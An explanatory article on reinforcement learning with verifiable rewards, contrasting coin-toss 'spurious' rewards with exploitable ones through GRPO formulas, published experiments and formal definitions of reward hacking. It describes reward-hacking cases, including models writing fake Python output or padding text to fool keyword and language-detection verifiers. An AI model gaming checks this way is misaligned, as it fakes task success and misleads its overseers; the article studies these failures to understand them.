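# Spurious rewards and reward hacking: how uninformative training signals differ from exploitable ones

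## Training on checked answers, and why random rewards were a surprise

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned from a large amount of text. It suits mathematics and programming especially well because a short program can often check the answer. Sometimes, however, the score has a loophole, and training pushes the model towards behaviour that collects points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Sometimes the score has nothing to do with the task. In 2025 a group of researchers found that a language model's results on a mathematics test can rise steeply even when coin tosses decide its scores. Researchers call this and some related cases "spurious rewards". Hacked and random rewards can look alike from the outside,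 since both produce training runs with misleading numbers. But they work quite differently, and understanding why requires knowing how training turns a score into a change in the model.

### From a checked answer to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a complete response to a given prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model, viewed as a distribution over responses, is called the policy.

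Each step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The policy generates several responses, called rollouts. Because their tokens are drawn at random, the rollouts differ, and only some may reach the right answer. A verifier then scores each one. In mathematics, the verifier is usually a small program that extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. As Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the score applies to the whole sequence and not to the intermediate steps. A response with nine correct lines and an error in the tenth therefore gets the same 0 as nonsense.

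A raw score of 1 says little by itself, since on an easy problem every rollout gets it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the DeepSeekMath project of 2024, therefore compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If the rewards in a group of G rollouts have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of rollout i, which earned the reward r_i, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

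If a group of four rollouts gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gives ±0.87, but the difference is not important.) If only the first rollout were right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If all four rollouts get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, so the algorithm sets every advantage to zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

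Now the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantage less probable. It does so by maximizing this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

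Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is everything before it. The old policy π_old produced the rollouts, and π_θ is the current policy, after any updates since then. The ratio ρ_t is the factor by which the token's probability has changed. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This is called clipping, and it limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective on one batch of rollouts.

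Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 under the old policy. If its rollout has a positive advantage, raising the token's probability improves the objective up to 0.60. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.40. On the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping can take effect on later updates from the same batch, which are common because producing rollouts takes a lot of compute.

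Researchers also track policy entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is. At a given position it is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens, and researchers usually average it over positions. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.06. Low entropy means that the model writes nearly the same thing every time. Clay and colleagues track entropy through training to gauge how certain the model has become, which is different from whether it is right.

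### Training reward and true reward

This procedure is not specific to mathematics, because the optimizer processes any numbers it receives in the same way. The training reward, which is the score the optimizer receives, can therefore differ from the true reward, which is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would give. With a good answer-checker the two mostly agree, though a lucky guess after bad reasoning still earns the full training reward. Researchers usually cannot measure the true reward directly, so they estimate it with tests not used in training.

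The best-known example of an agent earning a high reward without meeting the intended goal is older than RLVR. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other players, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

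DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make a distant goal easier to learn. In this game, the points changed which policy was optimal. Circling earned more reward than racing, so the optimizer was working correctly on the reward it had. This is reward hacking, in which the training reward rises through behaviour that leaves the true reward flat or falling. It depends on the reward favouring that behaviour over others, which a reward decided by coin toss does not do.

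### Coin tosses in place of answers

If the verifier ignores the response and tosses a coin, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 in a group of four are exactly as likely as 0, 1, 1, 0, and swapping one for the other flips the sign of every advantage. Averaged over many tosses, the advantage of any rollout is therefore zero. One would expect the policy to make small random changes without improving, or perhaps to get slowly worse as those changes damage it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, who later tested several algorithms on random rewards, call flat performance "the expected behavior".

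*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment. The group, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, posted the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Some earlier results had hinted that RLVR needs less supervision than people thought. One team, for instance, got large gains from a single training example. The coin-toss result goes much further, and the researchers wrote in their blog post that the findings "shocked" them.

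The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had tuned for mathematics and that many academic RLVR papers use. They took prompts from DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics questions with reference answers. Each batch contained 64 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 1,024 rollouts in total. They updated the model on 128 rollouts at a time, so each batch provided eight updates and clipping could take effect. They left out the penalty that many training recipes add for moving away from the starting model. They changed only the reward between runs.

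The test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory, with one attempt at each. Before training the model solved 49.4% of them. After 300 steps, Shao and colleagues report these changes:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The answer matches the reference | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the most common one among 64 responses from the model before training | +27.1 |
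| Wrong answer | The answer matches a majority answer that happens to be incorrect | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin lands heads, whatever the response | +21.4 |
| Format | The response contains a non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command for marking a final answer | +13.8 |

The paper describes the random-reward gain as nearly matching the gain from correct answers. This slightly overstates the result, since the 7.7-point gap amounts to some 38 problems out of 500. Still, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the improvement that correct answers did, and they beat the format reward, even though that reward selects for a particular format. For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the questions on which the model's majority answer was incorrect, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer.

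The random reward is the cleanest test of these rewards. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert explains that it is the only one whose advantages are independent of what the model writes. A format reward or a wrong label still ties the score to some feature of the text, so the model might be learning something useful from that feature.

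Shao and colleagues also repeated the run with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 instead of 0.5, and each time accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. The gain at 0.001 is striking because, with 16 rollouts per group, fewer than 2 groups in 100 contain any reward, and all rollouts in the remaining groups have zero advantage. With the probability at exactly zero, nothing changed, as the formula implies.

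The starting score of 49.4% is also unreliable, and if it is too low, it makes the gain from training look bigger. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to the wording of the prompt that irrelevant placeholder text can raise its score before any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list the paper among several whose reported scores they compare unfavourably with official or standardized evaluations.

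The gains from random rewards also depend on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder American school competition, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and every other reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Much of the effect therefore disappears on problems that the models cannot have seen in training.

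### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues tested the same rewards on nine more models. Random rewards also improved the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only after about 100 steps, while the other rewards took effect within 50. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which lack the extra mathematical tuning, clearly improved with every reward except the random one.

Outside the Qwen family, the effect mostly disappeared. The researchers tried four versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute whose training data anyone can inspect. With spurious rewards, these models barely improved or got worse. The two OLMo models stayed roughly flat, and improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. A lack of room to improve cannot explain this, because OLMo2-7B began at 9.0% on MATH-500 and its instruction-tuned version at 21.4%, both well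 below Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The starting score also does not predict which models benefit, since the two instruction-tuned Llama models began at 36.8%, close to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 36.2%.

Random rewards have also improved a model outside the Qwen family, though for about a year the effect could be read as peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random-reward training on prompts made of a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens took an OLMo 2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems. The effect evidently depends on the model's state and the prompts as well as the model family.

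Shao and colleagues show that the original result can't be explained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solving about half the problems. Assigning rewards by coin toss does reward many correct answers, but it also withholds the reward from just as many. Because GRPO centres the rewards on zero, it penalizes the unrewarded answers. The share of correct answers is therefore about the same among rewarded and penalized responses.

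The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The revised version emphasizes clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has, such as writing out its reasoning as Python code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that training brought out test answers the model had already memorized. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, discusses both explanations along with a third, based on the strength of the model, and concludes that the question is still open. All three explanations look outside the reward for the cause of the improved test scores, because a random reward carries no information about which answers are right.

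## What it means for a reward to carry no information about the task

The literature has no standard term for rewards like the coin toss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, call a reward spurious whenever it is misaligned with the true one, and treat the random reward as the standard example. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses the term for any reward "decoupled from genuine reasoning quality", including random, format-only and deliberately incorrect rewards. "Uninformative" is not much clearer, because it can describe either a reward that does not depend on the response at all or one that depends on some feature of the response unrelated to success at the task.

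If a coin toss decides the reward, no change in the model's behaviour during training can raise its average reward. If the reward is given for writing a `\boxed{}`, the model can raise its average by using `\boxed{}` more often, whether or not its answers get better. It therefore helps to ask both whether a reward depends on the response and whether it tracks success.

| What earns a 1 | Depends on the response? | Tracks success? |
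|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Yes | Yes |
| Any incorrect answer | Yes | Yes, in reverse |
| The right format | Yes | Only if well-formatted responses are more (or less) often correct |
| Heads in a coin toss | No | No |

A reward that ignores the response can't track success among responses to the same prompt, but it can appear to when responses to different prompts are pooled. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and a biased coin toss decides the reward, with a 90% chance of a reward on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one. If the model answers both problems equally often, correct responses earn the reward 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 26%. But GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, where the reward is still random. Whether a reward depends on the response and whether it tracks success therefore have to be checked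 separately for each prompt.

### The no-information theorem

*Probe with Participation Trophies* uses mutual information to prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. If a model solves a problem half the time, a perfect verifier's verdict carries one bit about whether a response is correct.

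Let X_t be the prompt at training step t, R_t the reward and H_t everything that happened in training before that step. Let C_t be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. If each reward is an independent draw with a fixed probability, unaffected by the prompt, the response or the history, then

$$I(R_t;\, C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0.$$

A coin toss that is independent of both the prompt and the response is also independent of anything calculated from them, including whether the response is correct.

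The theorem also covers whole training runs. If training doesn't use the verifier anywhere else, replacing it with any other verifier leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. To see why, suppose two laboratories train the same model with coin tosses as rewards. One has the right answer key, and the other has a key with every answer wrong. They start from the same parameters, take the prompts in the same order, and use the same random numbers for sampling tokens and tossing coins.

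On the first step, both models write the same responses. These responses would get different marks under the two keys, but neither laboratory uses its key to set the reward. Both models receive the same rewards from the coin flips, so the optimizer makes the same update and they begin the second step with the same parameters. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two runs are identical.

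This argument uses a coupling, which compares two random processes by running both on the same random draws. Real laboratories would not share their random numbers, but the answer key does not affect how likely any set of random numbers is, so each possible training run has the same probability in both laboratories. With an ordinary verifier, the argument fails at the first response on which the two keys disagree, because the rewards then differ.

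One part of the theorem can hold without the other, since independence from the answer key is a weaker property than randomness. A program that checks for a `\boxed{}` needs no answer key, so swapping keys would leave that training run unchanged too. But if boxed responses are correct more often than unboxed ones, the format reward does carry information about correctness. A majority vote among the model's own answers also needs no key and can carry such information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that training without labels can push a model in a definite direction and still satisfy the claim about swapped verifiers.

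The theorem concerns only what reaches the model through the reward, so it does not rule out the model changing or improving. The paper avoids claiming that the trained model has gained no information about the answers, because that would be true of any training. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so in the information-theoretic sense training has nothing to add. But a model may lack the ability to work the answer out, and training can change that ability without any feedback on correctness.

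### J, a measure of what a verifier tells apart

Most real verifiers fall somewhere between a perfect answer key and a coin toss. Two error rates describe them. The false-positive rate δ_FP is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate δ_FN is the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns 1 − δ_FN on average and an incorrect one earns δ_FP. The difference is

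$$J = (1 - \delta_{FN}) - \delta_{FP} = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}.$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, J, which is unrelated to the training objective J(θ). *Checking the Checkers* shows why J is the number that matters. The expected reward is δ_FP + J for a correct response and δ_FP for an incorrect one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the δ_FP shared by every response and leaves only the J term.

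A verifier that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 20% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.7. In a group of 20 rollouts, 10 of them correct, it would typically reward nine correct rollouts and two incorrect ones. The mean reward is 0.55, so correct rollouts average 0.35 above the mean and incorrect ones 0.35 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.50 gives average advantages of +0.70 and −0.70, compared with +1 and −1 for a perfect verifier.

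A lenient verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 90% of incorrect ones has J = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the average advantage is zero for correct and incorrect rollouts alike. Such a verifier can still look accurate in an audit. If 90% of the audited responses are correct, its verdicts are right 82% of the time, although they carry no information about which responses are correct.

For a reward of 0 or 1, J is zero exactly when the reward has zero mutual information with correctness. A biased coin has a J of zero because it rewards correct and incorrect responses at the same rate, so J is zero for every reward probability that Shao and colleagues tried. But J only measures whether the reward tracks correctness. A format reward can have a J of zero and still depend on the response, so the model can learn to get it.

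### What the sign of J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether verifier errors only slow training down or can also change where it ends. They sort the responses to a prompt into good and bad, and follow the probability p of a bad one. Their analysis is "mean-field", which means that it replaces the random outcome of each batch with the average outcome. The gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses comes to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the simplest case, p then changes at the rate

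$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate. Nothing else on the right can change sign, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes progress slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, partly because few groups then contain both kinds of response to compare.

If J is above zero, p falls towards zero and the model ends up always right. Reward errors affect only how long this takes; with a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, p does not move on average. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns the task. The exception is a model that never produces a correct response, which stays at zero accuracy whatever J is because training has no correct responses to reinforce.

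Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation. They treated the unit tests as a perfect verifier, then randomly flipped the verdicts to produce chosen error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, with eight rollouts per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

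| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change fits the theory in every row. The stronger claim that errors affect the speed of learning but not its end point remains untested, because every run with errors was still behind the error-free run when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would do.

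The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J does not determine the speed either. The formula can account for this, because σ also depends on the kind of error. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives. Using groups of eight narrows the difference, because the stricter verifier gives most groups no reward, but does not reverse it. The paper instead links the result to its late-stage convergence rates, which seems mistaken because those rates favour the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse.

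The collapse at −0.1 is much faster than the formula predicts for such a small J. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer responses, which then hit the length limit and get a reward of zero. This would add false negatives and push J down further.

At a J of zero, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or three or four problems out of 594. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with a reward that also had a J of zero. The formula predicts no average movement in either case, so it can't explain the difference. It assumes updates small enough that clipping has a negligible effect, and it leaves out random variation from sampling. Rad and colleagues treat that variation separately, by analogy with genetic drift in a population. Because each group has only G rollouts, the policy drifts randomly around the predicted path by an amount proportional to 1/√G. When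 J is zero, any movement comes from this drift and whatever the optimizer adds.

Other experiments give mixed support for J as a predictor of learning. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers the average J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained without flips. Flipping the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero, eliminated learning. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower progress.

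The theory also assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors random, and call errors systematic if they depend on the prompt and the response. With systematic errors, J can change as the model changes. Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to accept any response containing a certain rare word. If 1% of incorrect responses contain the word at the start of training, J is 0.99. If the model comes to use the word every time, the verifier accepts every response and J falls to zero. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that initial error rates are a poor guide to how training ends.

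J is an average, so a positive value can hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that let some faulty programs through but still favour correct ones overall. Faulty programs that passed did not become more common in any of three model families, as the theory predicts, but they became rarer in only one. Close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks an analyst could have identified before training.

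### How correctness can get in by other routes

A reward may carry no information about correctness while other parts of the experiment, most obviously the prompt, carry plenty. *Probe with Participation Trophies* replaced the questions with random tokens in an experiment on OLMo 2, keeping the mathematics instruction in 32 runs and omitting it from another 32. The best run with the instruction scored the 68.5% mentioned earlier, while all the runs without it scored between 14.5% and 23%.

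The best run makes the results look better than they were, though. With the instruction, the average final score was 17.5%, below the starting score of 20.5%. Four runs gained more than ten points and eight collapsed to 5% or less. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than ten points, up or down, and none of those without it did, which is strong evidence that the prompt affects how much the model changes. The evidence that it makes improvement more likely is weak, since four gains against none could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because only the random text used without it excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer".

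A prompt can contain part of the verifier. In the paper's programming task, each prompt quotes one of the tests that the program must pass. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which takes the prompt as given, and a coin toss still carries no information about whether the program passes. But the claim about swapping verifiers then holds only if the quoted test stays in the prompt after the swap.

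Data filtering can also introduce information about the task, and this is harder to spot. A developer might keep only the problems that the model sometimes gets right, on the grounds that those are the most useful for training, and then assign rewards at random. The reward would still be independent of every response, but a different answer key would have selected different problems and so produced a different run. Whether a filter has this effect depends on the information it uses. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. Under random rewards, that filter depends only on the random draws, so it adds no information about the task.

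Correct rewards early in a run can also affect later results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes five runs that used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and coin-toss rewards for the remaining 450. Three ended more than ten points above their starting score. Another reached 90.5% at step 100 but fell back to 3.0% by the end. Every reward after step 50 satisfies the theorem's equation, but these runs can't isolate the effect of random rewards, because the model had already trained on correct ones.

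Selection is the route that matters most for reading published results. Suppose a researcher trains several copies of a model on random rewards, tests them all and reports the best. Training used no information about correctness, but the choice of model did, because the test used the answer key. The paper proves that choosing one of N finished runs can give at most log₂ N bits about the verifier. The limit is three bits for eight runs, and about 7.3 bits for 32 runs with five saved checkpoints each (160 candidates).

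A few bits of information, used to choose which run to report, can make an enormous difference to a score. When the researchers trained the same OLMo 2 checkpoint on ordinary arithmetic problems with random rewards, the best of 32 runs finished at 78.0%, while the average was 14.0%, again below where the model started. Reporting only the best run would show a huge improvement even though the average score fell. Choosing that run over one that finished at zero takes a single bit.

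Choosing among checkpoints has the same effect within a single run. One run, trained on unrelated general-knowledge questions, scored 86.0% on arithmetic at step 300 and 22.5% at the end of training. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh problems would correct for a lucky score on the first test, but the researcher would still have used the answer key to choose it. Averaging the scores of all runs at a step fixed in advance avoids this problem.

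Selection can also happen before the reported runs begin. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a learning rate and one other setting chosen after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, whose scores depended on correct answers. The paper acknowledges that the theorem takes the training procedure as fixed and does not cover how it was chosen. The limit of log₂ N bits does not cover these earlier choices either.

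## What makes a reward exploitable

A model can raise its score under a format reward without getting better at the task, but it can't raise its score under a reward decided by a coin toss. A formal definition of reward hacking makes this difference precise.

### When two rewards form a hackable pair

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two rewards, such as a training reward and a true reward. Let V_train(π) be the average training reward that policy π earns, and V_true(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

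$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi') > V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi') < V_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

A training reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the training reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the robot earns a point only for the attic. These rewards are hackable because if the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises from 0 to 1 while the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no switch from one fixed list of rooms to another raises its reward while lowering the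 value to the owner.

That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, it earns 0.5 points and its work is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it instead always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, its reward rises to 1, but the value of its work to the owner falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. When every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them has the same average under every policy. The same is true when only policies that earn close to the maximum are allowed. Non-trivial unhackable rewards exist for finite sets of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition to rule out a degenerate case.

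Language models sample their outputs at random, so almost any imperfect verifier is hackable under the definition given by Skalse and colleagues, even an answer-checker that accepts only one wrong answer. They acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Whether a reward is exploitable in practice also depends on whether training can reach the behaviour that raises it.

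### Why a coin toss cannot be hacked

Suppose a coin toss gives a reward of 1 with probability q, whatever the response. For a prompt x, the policy's average training reward is

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, q = q,$$

because the probabilities of all possible responses y add up to 1. Every policy earns q on average, so no policy earns more than another, and the first inequality in the definition can never hold. The coin toss is therefore unhackable whatever the true reward is. Skalse and colleagues note that a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward. The same applies to a coin toss because their definition compares policies only by their average rewards.

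The proof also works if the odds differ between prompts, since the model doesn't choose its prompts, but it requires a single coin toss per response. If the verifier tossed a coin after every token and added up the results, longer responses would get more reward on average, and the model could learn to pad its responses.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, rule out the coin toss for a different reason. They consider the earlier definition too restrictive, and count a training reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. A coin toss has zero correlation with the true reward, so it isn't a proxy. They define hacking as optimizing a proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when people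 drive normally. But a policy trained to maximize average speed had its cars block the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left the cars behind them stuck.

Training on coin tosses can still harm a model. Hacking requires the training reward to rise while the true reward falls, but the true reward can also fall while the training reward stays at q. A policy that solves every problem earns the same reward as one that solves none, so the reward does not correct a model that is getting worse. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, eight of the 32 OLMo 2 runs that used a mathematics instruction and random rewards ended at 5% accuracy or less.

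### Random and systematic errors

Most verifiers are neither perfect nor random, so it matters how their errors arise. If the errors are random in the sense that Egashira and colleagues use, depending only on whether the response is correct, the false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same throughout training. The average training reward is then

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \delta_{FP} + J\,V_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

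If J is positive, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so they are unhackable. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random is therefore unhackable, while one that errs only by accepting responses containing some rare word is hackable. If J is negative, the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. This is hackable under Skalse's definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues would say that such a reward was never a reasonable proxy.

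Systematic errors also depend on other features of the prompt or response. A feature of the response that causes the error is called a trigger, and the model can learn to produce or avoid it.

Papers sometimes model systematic errors as random. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) models the verifier's errors as random noise, but one of its examples is a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. A checker that follows a fixed rule makes that mistake every time, and a model can avoid it by simplifying its fractions.

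Systematic false positives are more dangerous than systematic false negatives. If a verifier's only errors are false negatives, every response it rewards is correct, so a training reward of 0.9 requires an accuracy of at least 90%. Such a verifier is still hackable in the formal sense, because a model could gain reward while losing accuracy by swapping many correct answers that the verifier rejects for a few that it accepts. But raising the training reward further eventually forces accuracy up. If the verifier makes systematic false positives, the training reward can reach 1 while accuracy is zero.

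### Faulty verifiers on an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested these differences by adding errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers could measure the true reward throughout training.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps using DAPO, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. The difficulty was chosen so that both models would start at about 20% accuracy and reach about 90% with a perfect verifier.

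The paper distinguishes four outcomes. Training is ideal if the verifier makes almost no errors. It is delayed if accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up at a similar level. It plateaus if accuracy rises and then levels off well below the ideal run, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls. After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 fresh questions, with 16 attempts at each. These are the average accuracies:

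| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains a displayed LaTeX formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
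| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points. The exception was OLMo, which finished 13.5 points below the ideal run when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The experiment did not test whether more training would close this gap, so it is unclear whether the errors only delayed learning.

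When the verifier rejected displayed formulas, the models stopped writing them and then learned the task almost as usual. In a much harsher version, the verifier rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the program misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic, though with a longer delay. The true reward in this experiment counts only the final answer, so it doesn't reflect the change of language, which would matter to most users.

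The near-miss verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one. When the correct answer was 79.637, for example, it accepted anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. All four rollouts in a group then usually earned a reward of 1, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. Widening the tolerance from 10% to 100% lowered final accuracy by only a few more points.

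The two keywords produced very different results because the models did more than insert them. When rewarded for "Certainly", the models opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When rewarded for "python", they wrote a Python program followed by a made-up output, since they couldn't run the code. In one example, a model answered the sum above with −33.054.

The "Certainly" runs don't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because both models finished well above their starting accuracy, but they do count if reward hacking includes cases where the training reward rises while the true reward stalls. Sampling the untrained Qwen model's tokens less randomly, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, raised its accuracy to 53.3%, so some of the gain from training may come from more predictable output rather than better arithmetic.

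### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the keywords with a quantity they call conditional advantage. It measures whether responses containing a trigger are better or worse than average at the real task. They score every response with the perfect verifier, calculate its advantage A* within its group, and average over the set S_t of responses that contain the trigger t:

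$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

If two of ten responses to a question are correct, the mean true reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct response has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one has −0.5. Suppose two of the ten contain the trigger. If one of them is correct, the conditional advantage given the trigger is (2 − 0.5)/2 = +0.75. If both are wrong, it is −0.5.

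In the negative case, a perfect verifier would discourage the trigger. The faulty verifier accepts the two responses that contain the trigger as well as the two correct ones, so four of the ten earn a reward. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. All four rewarded responses therefore have an advantage of +1.22, and training reinforces the trigger as strongly as correct answers.

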